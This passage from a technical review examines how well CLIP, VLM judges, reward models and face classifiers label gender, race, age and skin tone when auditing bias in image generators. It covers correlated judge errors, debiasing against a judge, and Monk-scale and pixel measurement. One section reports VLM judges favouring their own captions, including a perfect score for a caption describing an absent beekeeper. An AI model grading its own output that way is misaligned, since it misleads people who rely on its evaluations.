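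The repair requires someone to list the groups in advance, and the list may not suit every prompt, such as one about a historical event. CLIP may also match male doctors to "male doctor" more closely than it matches female doctors to "female doctor", which would bring the skew back. The repaired score doesn't measure how many women a generator shows, so it can't replace an audit of shares.

*Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning* (Qiu, Dou and colleagues, 2023) found the same kind of bias in CLIPScore, using a much larger set of 92,049 photographs of people with various professions, activities and objects. The researchers checked whether CLIPScore preferred the correct caption for each photograph, such as "a woman who is an editor", to the same caption with the gender swapped. Its accuracy differed significantly between men and women for 55% of the professions,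 activities and objects, when chance would produce about 5%. It was better at recognising women among makeup artists and men among miners.

This test is close to what a CLIP judge does in an audit, since both compare a caption for a man with a caption for a woman. This makes it good evidence that CLIP's error rates depend on the occupation, at least in photographs of real people.

Qiu and colleagues also corrected the gender errors in a captioning model's output and tested whether CLIPScore reflected the corrections. The corrected and uncorrected captions had the same average score, and the uncorrected version scored higher in 53.7% of cases. To fix this, they added CIDEr, a measure of word overlap with captions written by people. The combined score showed no gender bias, but this was easy to achieve because the reference captions in the test always contained the right gender. An audit of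 generated images has no such reference. Its prompts are deliberately neutral, so word overlap with them can't show the demographics of the people pictured.

Newer scoring models have similar biases. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models, which score pictures so that developers can filter them or train a generator to make better ones. The study used sets of pictures matched except for race or gender. VQAScore, which uses a VLM's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether a picture shows the prompt, ranked pictures of White people above those of Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones. For occupations, the reward models' scores tracked the share of women in the US workforce.

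Many reward models learn from people's choices between pictures and can pick up the biases in those choices. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) finds gender and ethnicity biases in such choices and examines how they carry over to the models trained on them. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports a preference for attractive faces in both the raters and the models, though it notes that some of its edited faces may have been better edits. Calibrating a judge's gender labels requires asking people whether they see a woman, not which picture they prefer.

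### Does a second judge help?

Suppose three judges each have the invented judge's error rates. If they err independently, a majority vote gives 10.0% women on the CEO images, which is the true share. If they make identical mistakes, the vote gives 11.7%, the same as one judge alone. How much a panel helps depends on how close its judges' errors are to independent.

A formula from survey statistics converts the correlation into a number of effective votes. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

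effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

As the panel grows, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judges. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand judges provide no more evidence than two independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this kind of limit for AI judges that are equally accurate and equally correlated.

Measured correlations between models are high enough for the ceiling to matter. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 VLMs from eight families on three sets of questions about images. On the largest set, the correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. By a related measure, the 17 models were equivalent to 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters, depending on the question set. A simple majority vote was right 86.25% of the time, and the best single model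 86.29%.

Studies of other tasks report similar numbers. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns labels for online shopping, 21 judge configurations provided about 2.6 effective votes. The error correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven families provided about two effective votes when labelling whether one text followed from another. Their labels were compared with the majority view of 100 human annotators.

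These studies didn't measure errors in gender or race labels, and part of the correlation comes from some questions being hard for every model. But when there are only two labels, judges that are wrong about the same image must give the same wrong answer, whereas on open questions their wrong answers can differ and split the vote.

The closest evidence for gender comes from the faceless figures that Marin-Llobet and colleagues showed to four VLMs. When forced to guess, all four labelled every chef and at least 98% of waiters male, although most US waiters are women. None labelled a majority of the figures female in any occupation where men dominate the workforce. Two successive versions of Qwen gave the same percentages for at least nine of the 15 occupations. A second judge would therefore have agreed with the first on almost every chef and waiter, and a newer version of the same judge would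 have added almost no information.

Models from the same family can also favour each other's output. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 VLMs caption 4,500 images and then score all the captions, including their own. A good caption might score highly with every judge, and some judges give high scores to all captions, so the researchers adjusted for each captioning model's average quality and each judge's usual scores.

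After the adjustment, all 12 models favoured their own captions. Models built on Qwen tended to favour each other, and LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later models that had inherited parts of its training. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one of its own captions a perfect score even though it described a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Some models from different companies also favoured each other, strongly so in the case of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, so choosing judges from different developers doesn't guarantee independence.

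A mixed panel of five models almost eliminated the self-preference and agreed with human ratings about as well as the best single judge. But Koyama and colleagues had set the panel's weights using more than 26,000 human ratings, so the result is evidence for combining diverse models with human data, not for using the models alone.

It is unclear how much of this applies to demographic audits. A model may prefer its own captions because it finds their wording likely, which wouldn't happen with a label such as "woman". When the judge and the generator come from the same developer, as when GPT-5 mini judges an OpenAI image model, that is a reason to check the labels, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

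A second judge from another family is still useful for finding doubtful images. In the example, the two judges disagreed on 38 of the 2,000 images, and one of them was wrong each time. A person could correct those 38 quickly, but checking only the disagreements would miss the 55 images that both judges mislabelled. The people checking the labels therefore also need a random sample of the images on which the judges agree.

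### Clusters instead of labels

An auditor can also avoid a judge's labels by using an algorithm to group pictures with similar embeddings, then comparing how the pictures from different prompts are distributed across the groups. No model has to label a picture "woman" or "man", but the groups depend on the embeddings, which have a skew of their own.

We have little direct evidence on how well such clusters work for audits, but two findings suggest caution. Kuchlous and colleagues found that in CLIP's text embeddings, nine of 12 occupations, including "teacher" and "librarian", were closer to their male version than their female one. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues changed the clothing of their faceless figures from blue to pink, the VLMs' internal association with men became much weaker. Clusters made from such representations could group people partly by the colour of their clothes.

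When gender was visible in a picture, a simple classifier trained on the internal representations identified it with up to 97% accuracy, so clusters might separate clear cases well. In unclear cases, the representations and the answers often differed. Some models associated babysitters with women internally but still answered "male". An auditor who replaced the answers with clusters would therefore get different errors, but not necessarily fewer. To report a share of women, someone would also still have to look at each cluster and label whom it shows.

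### Debiasing a generator against its own judge

The problem becomes more serious when a developer uses the judge to correct the generator. Suppose the developer adjusts the generator until the invented judge reports 50% women. At that level, the judge misses more women than it wrongly adds, so the true share is 54%. A second audit with the same judge will report 50% again, and the correction will look like a complete success.

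This error is small, and human labels could correct it if the judge's error rates stayed the same. But debiasing the generator can change those rates, because the generator can reach the target either by drawing more women or by drawing men with features that the judge associates with women. If the judge's specificity fell from 0.97 to 0.80 as a result, it would report 50% women when the true share was 43%. Error rates measured before the debiasing would then give the wrong correction, so people would need to label a new sample from the changed generator.

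Optimising images against a biased score can change who appears in them. Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted the starting noise of generated images to raise their scores from reward models, using prompts that didn't mention race or gender. With two of the reward models, HPS and ImageReward, more than 80% of the pictures of Black people counted as pictures of White people after the adjustment. With CLIP as the score, more than a quarter of the pictures of women changed to count as pictures of men. The researchers were trying to improve the pictures, not balance demographics, so the experiment doesn't show how much debiasing would change a gender classifier's error rates.

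Qiu and colleagues found a milder example in captioning. When they trained a model to earn higher CLIPScores, its scores improved but its gender error rate rose from 6.3% to 6.8%. On a second dataset, which had human-written reference captions, rewarding overlap with those captions seemed to lower the error rate slightly, from 1.4% to 1.2%.

A developer can use a model's labels for debiasing and still test the result independently. Ali and colleagues tried several ways of removing gender and race information from CLIP's embeddings. They trained some versions on annotated faces and others on CLIP's own predictions of the same attributes. They tested both kinds on FairFace, whose gender and race labels come from outside annotators, so a version that had only learned to fit CLIP's predictions would have had no advantage.

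## Errors in labelling gender and race, group by group

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of commercial software that labels people's gender in photographs. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* recounts that the systems did worst on Black women. Anyone who looked only at accuracy overall or for women as a whole would have underestimated that failure.

Researchers can now train and test judges on FairFace's racially balanced photographs. According to *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), the FairFace classifier gets gender right 94% of the time, but race right for 93.7% of White people and only 75.4% of everyone else. *Mapping Bias in Vision Language Models* (Sasse, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP and several versions of LLaVA, an open VLM built on CLIP's image encoder, on 2,000 portraits. LLaVA scored about 5 points higher than CLIP on gender and about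 30 points higher on race. Race is still harder than gender for VLMs, and most of their errors fall on a few groups.

### Gender

*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) tested nine open VLMs on 1,988 FairFace photographs, 142 for each combination of gender and race. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four other models on pictures of 120 women and 120 men from Casual Conversations, a video collection made for fairness testing.

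| Judge | Photographs | Women labelled correctly | Men labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | FairFace | 98.4% | 95.4% |
| InternVL2.5 | FairFace | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | FairFace | 94.5% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Casual Conversations | 94.2% | 99.2% |
| Gemma 3n | Casual Conversations | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Casual Conversations | 94.2% | 97.5% |
| Phi-4 | Casual Conversations | 93.3% | 97.5% |

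Five of the seven models mislabel women more often than men, but the gaps are small. Gemini's gap comes from seven mislabelled women and one mislabelled man, which could be chance. If its error rates held for the invented CEO images, its labels would give 10.2% women where the true share is 10%. For a balanced generator, they would give 47.5% instead of 50%.

These numbers may not hold for other pictures. Phi-4 labelled 95.4% of people correctly in the first edition of Casual Conversations but 48.8% in the second, which is no better than guessing.

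How closely a picture is cropped can also affect a VLM's accuracy. Atabuzzaman and Thomas showed each model the same people twice, once cropped close to the face and once with some background. The three FairFace models in the table changed by less than four points. Some diffusion VLMs, which fill in an answer over several rounds instead of writing it word by word, changed much more. LLaDA-V, for example, correctly labelled 73% of women in the close crop and 97% in the wide one, while its accuracy on men stayed at about 94%. Half the people were women, but LLaDA-V labelled 40% of people as women in the close crops and 51% in the wide ones. An auditor who crops faces before passing them to a VLM should therefore measure the VLM's error rates on cropped faces too.

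DeepFace, the older face classifier, is less reliable than its published accuracy suggests. *Unmasking LAION-5B* cites 97% accuracy for gender on one collection of photographs. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* measured 81% on 40,000 generated faces, using the gender named in each prompt as the correct answer. FairFace's labels matched the prompts on 99.2% of the same images, so the generators had nearly always drawn the requested gender and the errors were DeepFace's.

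Gupta and Brown's figure of 76.4% men came from DeepFace. If every error in the larger test was a woman labelled as a man, DeepFace would report 69% men for a generator that produced equal numbers of men and women. The test doesn't give the direction of the errors, though, and DeepFace was more accurate in Gupta and Brown's own check of 50 images.

### Race

For race, Atabuzzaman and Thomas gave the models FairFace's seven categories as a multiple-choice question. These are the proportions labelled correctly in the wide crops:

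| True category | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 87% | 90% | 84% |
| East Asian | 87% | 92% | 96% |
| White | 84% | 80% | 62% |
| Indian | 76% | 70% | 75% |
| Middle Eastern | 54% | 58% | 33% |
| Latino | 39% | 54% | 52% |
| Southeast Asian | 51% | 42% | 20% |
| All | 68% | 69% | 60% |

The models label race well for Black and East Asian people and badly for Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian people. Black people are no longer the group with the most errors, at least in these tests of race labels. All three models are fairly small and none is recent, so the commercial models of late 2026 may do better.

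An auditor also needs to know which wrong label the judge chooses. Atabuzzaman and Thomas publish the two most common labels for each group, but only for close crops and only for LLaVA-1.5 and three diffusion models. Two of the diffusion models, LaViDa-Dream and LaViDa-LLaDA, share an image encoder and training procedure but have different language models.

| True category | LLaVA-1.5 | LaViDa-Dream | LaViDa-LLaDA |
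|---|---|---|---|
| Latino | White 37%, Latino 24% | East Asian 63%, Black 19% | Indian 37%, White 24% |
| Middle Eastern | White 45%, Middle Eastern 22% | East Asian 44%, White 26% | White 35%, Indian 25% |
| Southeast Asian | East Asian 73%, Middle Eastern 14% | East Asian 84%, Middle Eastern 6% | East Asian 42%, Indian 32% |
| Indian | Indian 73%, East Asian 9% | East Asian 40%, Indian 25% | Indian 64%, Black 18% |
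| White | White 80%, East Asian 13% | White 56%, East Asian 34% | White 64%, East Asian 18% |

Suppose 60% of the people in a generator's images are White, 20% are Latino and 20% are Middle Eastern. LLaVA-1.5 would label 64% of them White, because the Latino and Middle Eastern people it labels as White outnumber the White people it misses. LaViDa-Dream would label 42% East Asian, although none are, while LaViDa-LLaDA would label at most 21% East Asian. Both LaViDa models label 41% of the close crops correctly, so their overall accuracy doesn't reveal this difference.

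Some of these errors come more from the categories than from the models. FairFace's labels record how annotators perceived each person, and people find some groups hard to tell apart. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, 19 people labelled the race of 300 generated faces. Their labels matched the race named in the prompt for 97% of Black, 96% of Asian and 89% of White faces, but they often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. They labelled Middle Eastern faces as Indian more often than as Middle Eastern.

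This kind of ambiguity can't explain everything in the table. Atabuzzaman and Thomas point out that the two LaViDa models put the same Latino faces in different categories, which wouldn't happen if both responded to the same unclear faces as the annotators did. The people in the labelling study also didn't mistake most Latino faces for East Asian ones.

Merging categories removes some of the errors. In the close crops, LLaVA-1.5 labels 8% of Southeast Asian faces correctly and another 73% as East Asian. With a single Asian category, its accuracy on these faces would be 81%, and its overall accuracy would rise from 56% to about 67%. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* grouped Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern people under "Others" for similar reasons, so it has no separate share for each.

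### Age, and combinations of groups

Age is harder still to label. Elobaid counted an answer as correct if it was within five years of the person's age, and even Gemini was correct for only 54% of people. The open models did worst on people aged 70 or over, with between 8% and 32% correct. Qwen2.5-Omni's most common answer for this group was 60. It placed 2% of all the people in the test in the oldest group, which made up a sixth of them. Many of these errors would not affect an audit with one category for everyone over 60, but an audit that counted people over 70 separately would miss most of that group.

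Neither study reports how often the models get gender right for groups such as Black women or Asian men, which is the kind of breakdown that Gender Shades provided. Elobaid reports results by race and gender together for only one task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Gemini was right for 94.5% of the pairs of Black women and 80.1% of the pairs of Asian women. A model could fail at that task and still label gender well, so auditors can't use these figures to correct a group's measured share of the generated images.

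The judge is also more likely to mislabel a combination of attributes than a single one, because every label has to be right. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* reports that FairFace is 97% accurate for gender, 90% for race and 73% for age. If the errors were independent, FairFace would get all three right for 64% of people.

The same audit estimates that young Black women make up 5.3% of the world's population. If a generator matched this figure, FairFace would then label about 3.4% of its images as young Black women, plus any images of other people that it mislabelled as such. The eight generators in the audit averaged 1.3%. Labelling errors of ordinary size could therefore explain part of the shortfall, but probably not all of it.

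### FairJudge, and labels taken from the prompt

Al Sahili, Fetanat and colleagues (2025), in *FairJudge*, tried to make VLM judges more reliable by giving them better instructions. The judge receives a closed list of labels for each attribute. It may choose only a label that visible evidence supports, must give a short reason, and answers "unspecified" when the evidence is insufficient. People can inspect the reasons, but they don't affect the score.

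The researchers compared three VLMs under this protocol with CLIP and DeepFace, on FairFace and on their own dataset, DIVERSIFY. The 469 generated images in DIVERSIFY vary the setting, clothing and religious symbols as well as the person.

| Judge | FairFace, gender | FairFace, race | DIVERSIFY, gender | DIVERSIFY, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace | 75% | 48% | not tested | not tested |
| CLIP | 94% | 69% | 78% | 33% |
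| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 88% | 98% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 99% | 46% |
| LLaMA-4 | 97% | 71% | 98% | 40% |

On FairFace, GPT-4.1 labels race much more accurately than the older tools. The size of its lead is uncertain, because Al Sahili and colleagues ran DeepFace on only 70% of the photographs, and *Unmasking LAION-5B* cites a race accuracy of 68% for DeepFace on the same collection. The comparison with the open VLMs is also uncertain, because the shortened version of the prompt in the paper has one category for all Asian people, which would remove the most common confusion in the seven-way test.

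Race scores on DIVERSIFY were low. White people make up 36% of the set, so a judge that labelled everyone White would have beaten CLIP. But some of the errors counted against the judges may be the generator's, because Al Sahili and colleagues took the correct answers from the prompts and nobody labelled the finished images. If a prompt asked for a Latino man and the generator drew a man whom most people would call White, a judge that answered "White" was marked wrong.

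A low score can mean that the judge misread the image or that the generator ignored the prompt. If GPT-4.1 were as accurate on DIVERSIFY as on FairFace, its 48% score would imply that the generator drew the requested race in only about 54% of the images. The label list may also have lowered the score, since the shortened prompt has no "Middle Eastern" option, although 9.6% of the images carry that label. Abstentions may have lowered it too, since in a related experiment the researchers counted "unspecified" as an error for race.

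High scores are easier to interpret than low ones. The VLMs' labels matched the requested gender in at least 98% of the images, which would be very unlikely unless the generator usually drew that gender and the VLMs usually labelled it correctly.

*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) got high scores for race as well. It used prompts such as "a group of three Black women" and kept the images in which a face detector found the right number of people. On these 1,832 faces, FairFace and CLIP labels matched the prompt 95–96% of the time for race and over 99% for gender.

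CLIP scored 33% on race in one set of generated images and about 95% in another. The second set used fewer categories and cropped faces, both of which make the task easier. Naming the race in the prompt may also lead a generator to draw people with features more typical of that race than it would for "a photo of a CEO". A judge's accuracy on such faces could then be higher than in the audit itself.

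### What one accuracy figure leaves open

*FairJudge* reports only overall accuracy for each attribute, and even GPT-4.1's 96% for gender leaves a wide range of possible audit results. Suppose half the people in the test were women. If all the errors were women labelled as men, GPT-4.1 would mislabel 8% of women. In the invented CEO images, where the true share of women is 10%, it would then label 9.2% of the CEOs as women. If all the errors were men labelled as women, it would mislabel 8% of men and label 17.2% of the CEOs as women.

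*BiasIG* has a more accurate judge but the same gap in its reporting. Its developers fine-tuned Mini-InternVL, a VLM with about 4 billion parameters, on FairFace and tested it on 1,000 generated images covering every race, sex and age group in their scheme. Ten trained annotators from several ethnic backgrounds provided the correct labels, which makes this a better test than one based on prompts.

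| Judge | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 71.4% | 37.9% |
| BLIP-2 | 97.4% | 77.1% | 69.6% |
| Mini-InternVL before training on FairFace | 100% | 74.3% | 82.1% |
| Mini-InternVL after training on FairFace | 100% | 98.6% | 95.2% |

A small model trained for the task may therefore judge better than a larger general one, and it costs less to run. But the test did not include the hardest racial distinctions. The four categories in *BiasIG* are White, Black, East Asian and South Asian. It leaves out Latino people on the grounds that they have no single appearance, and it has no Middle Eastern or Southeast Asian category.

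The results also don't show which groups the judge mislabelled. An accuracy of 98.6% means 14 wrong labels for race. If all 14 were for images of South Asian people, and each race made up a quarter of the images, the judge would have mislabelled 5.6% of the South Asian images. The perfect score for sex is less conclusive for small groups. The scheme has 24 combinations of race, sex and age, with about 42 images each if evenly split. Zero errors in 42 images is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%.

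The developers write that their judge does better than human consensus in ambiguous cases. Their test can't establish this, because it used the human labels to decide whether the judge was right.

### Recognising a group and judging a person

Besides mislabelling people, biased VLMs can attribute character traits to some groups more readily than to others. In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) asked five VLMs whether the people in 5,010 photographs had traits such as "loyal" or "snobbish", which a photograph can't show. Their benchmark, GRAS, compares how readily a model answers "yes" for people of different genders, races, ages and skin tones. The models attributed negative traits more readily to men than to women, and especially readily to Middle Eastern people.

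On the GRAS scale, where 0 means no detectable bias and 100 is the maximum, all five models scored between 98 and 100. The score counts the traits for which at least one of five phrasings gives a statistically significant difference between groups. It doesn't measure how large the differences are, so a score of 98 doesn't mean that the biases are near their maximum size. With thousands of photographs, even small differences are significant, and an unbiased model would score between 5 and 23 because it would fail some tests by chance. The results are still good evidence that such biases are common in these models.

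An audit of each group's share of the images depends on how accurately the judge labels the groups. A judge could rate men's character lower than women's and still report the right share of women if it labelled gender correctly, or it could mislabel women without any such bias. The GRAS scores therefore don't show how far to correct a share. Stereotypes can affect labels too, as when VLMs had to guess the gender of faceless construction workers, but an auditor would detect that by measuring labelling errors for each occupation.

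Malik and colleagues' results on wording are more directly useful. The same model gave significantly different answers to "Is the person loyal?" and "Does the person look loyal?" They didn't test whether questions about gender are equally sensitive to wording, but an auditor can easily check this by wording the question to the judge in several ways.

Judgements about people matter more when an audit requires them. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, people and VLMs rated how stereotyped generated images were. Their ratings correlated at 0.84 for stereotypes about visible traits (race, gender, profession and age), but only at 0.51 to 0.60 for the other categories. Individual ratings could differ sharply even for visible traits. People gave a picture of a woman in an office full of hunting trophies an average rating of 0.42, while both VLMs gave it 4.

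### Levels and shifts

The attractiveness classifier in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* is a judge of this second kind. It sorts faces into low, medium and high attractiveness. The error rates mentioned earlier, 23% for women and 9% for men, come from comparing its labels with human ratings of 462 pictures of women and 462 of men. These pictures appear to include the ones used to train it, so its error rates on new faces could be higher.

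The classifier also rated women as highly attractive more often than human raters did. Human raters put 25% of the women and 3.5% of the men in the high category, while the classifier put 37% of the women and 4% of the men there. An audit that used the classifier's labels would therefore report a gap of 33 points between women and men, when the gap in the human ratings was 22.

The audit's main results are shifts, or changes from a neutral prompt to an emotional one. False labels that are equally common under both prompts therefore cancel out. The researchers rely on this cancellation for the 13.9-point rise in low-attractiveness faces under prompts for anger.

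The cancellation is only partial, because emotional prompts also change who appears in the images. Prompts with negative emotions produced more men. The classifier mislabels 8.9% of medium-rated men as low, compared with 13.6% of medium-rated women, so more men should mean fewer false "low" labels.

Age has the opposite effect, because anger raised the proportion of middle-aged people from 7.5% to 53.8%, and the classifier errs on 24% of middle-aged faces but only 8% of young ones. If everyone else was young and all the extra errors were false "low" labels, the change in age would add about 7 points, half of the measured rise. There would still be a rise, but it could be much smaller than reported.

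The audit's race results have a similar weakness. When prompts asked for White people with a given emotion, FairFace labelled 70% of the happy faces, 72% of the angry ones and 80% of the disgusted ones as White. The paper concludes that FairFace doesn't inflate the White share under negative emotions, but recognising more of the White faces does raise the measured share. If 60% of the faces were White under both happiness and disgust, this difference alone would make the measured share 6 points higher under disgust, the same direction as the shift the audit reports for negative emotions. The generators may also have drawn less recognisably White faces when asked for happy ones. Because the test took its correct labels from the prompts, it can't show whether the difference came from FairFace or the generators.

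## Measuring skin tone with models and with pixels

Judges label race least reliably for Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian people, and human viewers also disagree about many of these faces. An auditor who measures skin tone doesn't have to sort anyone into those groups. Skin tone also matters in its own right. Sociologists use the term colorism for disadvantages linked to skin tone, including among people of the same race. A generator can reproduce colorism without changing how many people of each race it shows.

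Mucher and colleagues found that generators differ in how light they make the skin of people their judge labelled Black, which a count by race would miss. On a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), the average skin lightness of these people was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, 48.0 for Flux Schnell and 50.1 for Imagen 4 Fast.

Auditors can measure skin tone by asking a VLM to match the face to a chart, or by computing a colour from the pixels. Clothing and setting can influence the VLM's answer, while lighting and make-up change the pixels and therefore the computed colour.

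### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

The Fitzpatrick scale, which dates from 1975, sorts skin into six types by how it reacts to ultraviolet light, from always burning to hardly ever burning. According to *Skin Deep* (2023), the first version was explicitly for white people. *FACET* (2023), a set of labelled photographs for testing image models, avoids it because the scale has too little variety among darker tones and is unreliable when people apply it to pictures.

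The Monk Skin Tone scale has ten tones, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). Ellis Monk, who studies social perception and inequality, created the scale, and Google released it in 2022 for use in computer vision. It comes as flat swatches with exact colour values and as shaded spheres, called orbs, that show how each tone varies with light.

*Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2024) compared Monk and Fitzpatrick ratings with readings from a colorimeter, a handheld device that measures skin colour under its own lamp. About 1,750 people rated their own skin. A statistical model using measured colour and a few other factors explained 57% of the variation in Monk ratings and 30% in Fitzpatrick ratings. One Monk step corresponded to 7.4 units of lightness and one Fitzpatrick step to 14.7, while measured skin lightness ranged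 from about 30 to 70.

However, the Monk swatches match light skin poorly. When people chose one of the five lightest swatches, their skin differed more from that swatch than from the colour they chose on a new ten-colour scale. Cook and colleagues designed the new scale, so they had an interest in the result, but the colorimeter readings support it. The poor match matters for audits because most people in generated images have light skin.

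Ten steps are also more than people can reliably tell apart. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026), three annotators assigned Monk tones to 1,000 people. Pairs of annotators chose the same tone 38.8% of the time and were within one step 88% of the time. For *TrueSkin*, Lu (2025) tried the Monk scale and a 36-colour alternative, but annotators reached a consensus on fewer than 30% of the images, so Lu used six categories. A one-step difference between two pictures is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in skin tone, but the same difference between the averages of two sets of hundreds of pictures can be strong evidence if the errors don't differ systematically between the sets.

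Both scales also reduce skin colour to a single range from light to dark. *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) proposes measuring hue as well, because skin of the same lightness can be redder or yellower.

### Matching a face to the Monk chart

In *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) used a VLM to judge skin tone. For each picture, they sent the VLM an image of the ten Monk orbs, the picture and a standard instruction. The VLM replied with a whole number from 1 to 10.

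To choose a judge, Maurya and colleagues tested three VLMs on MST-E, a benchmark of 1,515 photographs of 19 people in varied lighting and poses. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, credits Monk with the final labels. Each VLM labelled the whole set three times. For comparison, 60 people labelled 108 photographs each in a web survey advertised with QR codes in a university library and another campus building in Munich.

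| Labeller | Average error in Monk steps | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.93 | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.98 | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.35 | 19% |
| Average of the 60 people | 1.46 | 26% |
| Best of the 60 people | 1.20 | 37% |

GPT-5 mini had a smaller average error than the best human rater, although that rater chose exactly the right tone slightly more often. The human raters were volunteers in a web survey, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-5 mini would do better than trained annotators. The benchmark also has only 19 people across ten tones, or about two per tone, which is too few to establish how well a judge rates dark skin in general.

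### Computing a colour from the pixels

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, measured skin tone with a program that works in four steps:

1. **Correct the lighting.** The program evens out the contrast and blends the result equally with the original. It then finds the brightest pixels in the background, assumes that they should be white, and shifts the colours of the whole image accordingly.
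2. **Find the skin.** It detects the largest face and locates its features. It keeps the cheeks, jaw, nose and forehead, and removes the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth.
3. **Choose one colour.** It sorts the skin pixels into four clusters of similar colour, then averages the largest clusters until they cover at least 36% of the skin. This limits the effect of glare and deep shadow.
4. **Find the nearest swatch.** It compares this colour with each Monk swatch and assigns the closest tone.

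The comparison uses CIELAB, a system that describes a colour by its lightness (L\*), its position between green and red (a\*) and its position between blue and yellow (b\*). Distances in CIELAB roughly match the differences people see. In its simplest form, the distance between two colours is:

ΔE = √((L₁ − L₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²)

Other auditors skip the swatches. Mucher and colleagues average the skin pixels and report the CIELAB values directly, partly because they found neighbouring Monk colours hard to distinguish. An older measure, the individual typology angle, combines lightness and yellowness:

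angle = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*) × 180/π

Lighter skin has a higher angle. The formula leaves out a\*, so redness affects the angle only if it changes the other two values.

*Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) favours pixel measurement because human ratings are inconsistent, whereas a program gives the same answer every time. But that answer can still be wrong, as Matias and colleagues found when they tested a program called stone, which assigns Monk tones from the colours in an image. On MST-E, it chose the right tone for 14% of photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. A neural network that they trained on labelled photographs of other people chose the right tone for 40% and came within one step of it for 86%.

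Generated images cause similar problems. Lu's collection has 7,299 images, about three-quarters of them from the generator FLUX.1-dev. A pixel program using the typology angle identified the right one of six tones for 25% of the images, while five open VLMs scored between 40% and 49%. Lu chose images for their varied lighting, so pixel methods should do better on the plain portraits that many audits use.

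The VLM scores are hard to interpret as well. Lu asked each model for a one-word description of the person's skin, then counted "Caucasian" as light and "Black" as dark. A model could therefore have scored points by naming the person's race instead of their skin colour.

### Darker skin for low-income prompts

Maurya and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to test whether generators associate poverty with darker skin. They asked three generators for ID-style portraits of people in 210 occupations, each "from a high income family" and "from a low income family". Each prompt had a loose version and a strict one that also required a plain background, a neutral expression and no make-up. This produced 2,515 usable portraits. The table shows their average Monk tone, where higher numbers mean darker skin.

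| Generator | High income | Low income | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Image mini (OpenAI) | 3.52 | 5.13 | 1.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Google) | 2.88 | 4.42 | 1.54 |
| Grok 2 Image (xAI) | 4.26 | 5.06 | 0.79 |

These differences are too large to be due to chance, since their 95% confidence intervals extend no more than 0.16 steps either side. They aren't due to the mix of occupations either, because every occupation appears with both incomes. With the strict prompts, the differences were still 1.52, 1.43 and 0.64 steps. The same company developed the judge and the first generator, but this probably isn't the main cause, because Google's generator shows almost the same difference.

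It is still unclear how accurately GPT-5 mini judges skin tone in these images. Maurya and colleagues acknowledge that they tested it only on photographs of real people and that it may behave differently on generated images. They also report only its average error across all skin tones, without showing how the error varies by tone or whether the model tends to rate skin too light or too dark.

As with gender labels, errors that follow the same pattern for both incomes can't create a difference where there is none, but they can shrink a real one. If GPT-5 mini avoided both ends of the scale, the measured difference would be too small.

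If GPT-5 mini's errors depend on income, they could create a difference in measured skin tone between the income groups. Suppose the model treats worn clothes or a tired expression as a sign of darker skin. If it labelled the low-income portraits 0.8 steps too dark and the high-income ones 0.8 steps too light, it would report a difference of 1.6 steps between portraits with identical skin tones. Its average error would be 0.8 steps, which is lower than its error on the benchmark. The benchmark score therefore can't rule out that the judge produced the entire effect.

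People make related errors. In *Looking the Part*, Freeman, Penner and colleagues (2011) showed participants faces ranging from White to Black, paired with high-status or low-status clothes. They were more likely to categorise a face as Black when the clothes were low-status, especially if the face was ambiguous.

Perceived race can in turn affect perceived skin tone. In a second experiment by Cook and colleagues, 1,523 people rated photographs of eight other people, four Black and four White. Raters of every race placed the White people about two steps lighter on the Monk scale than Black people with the same measured lightness. Eight faces is a small sample, but the shift is larger than any of the income differences in the table. A VLM could learn both associations from human descriptions of images, although neither study tested a VLM.

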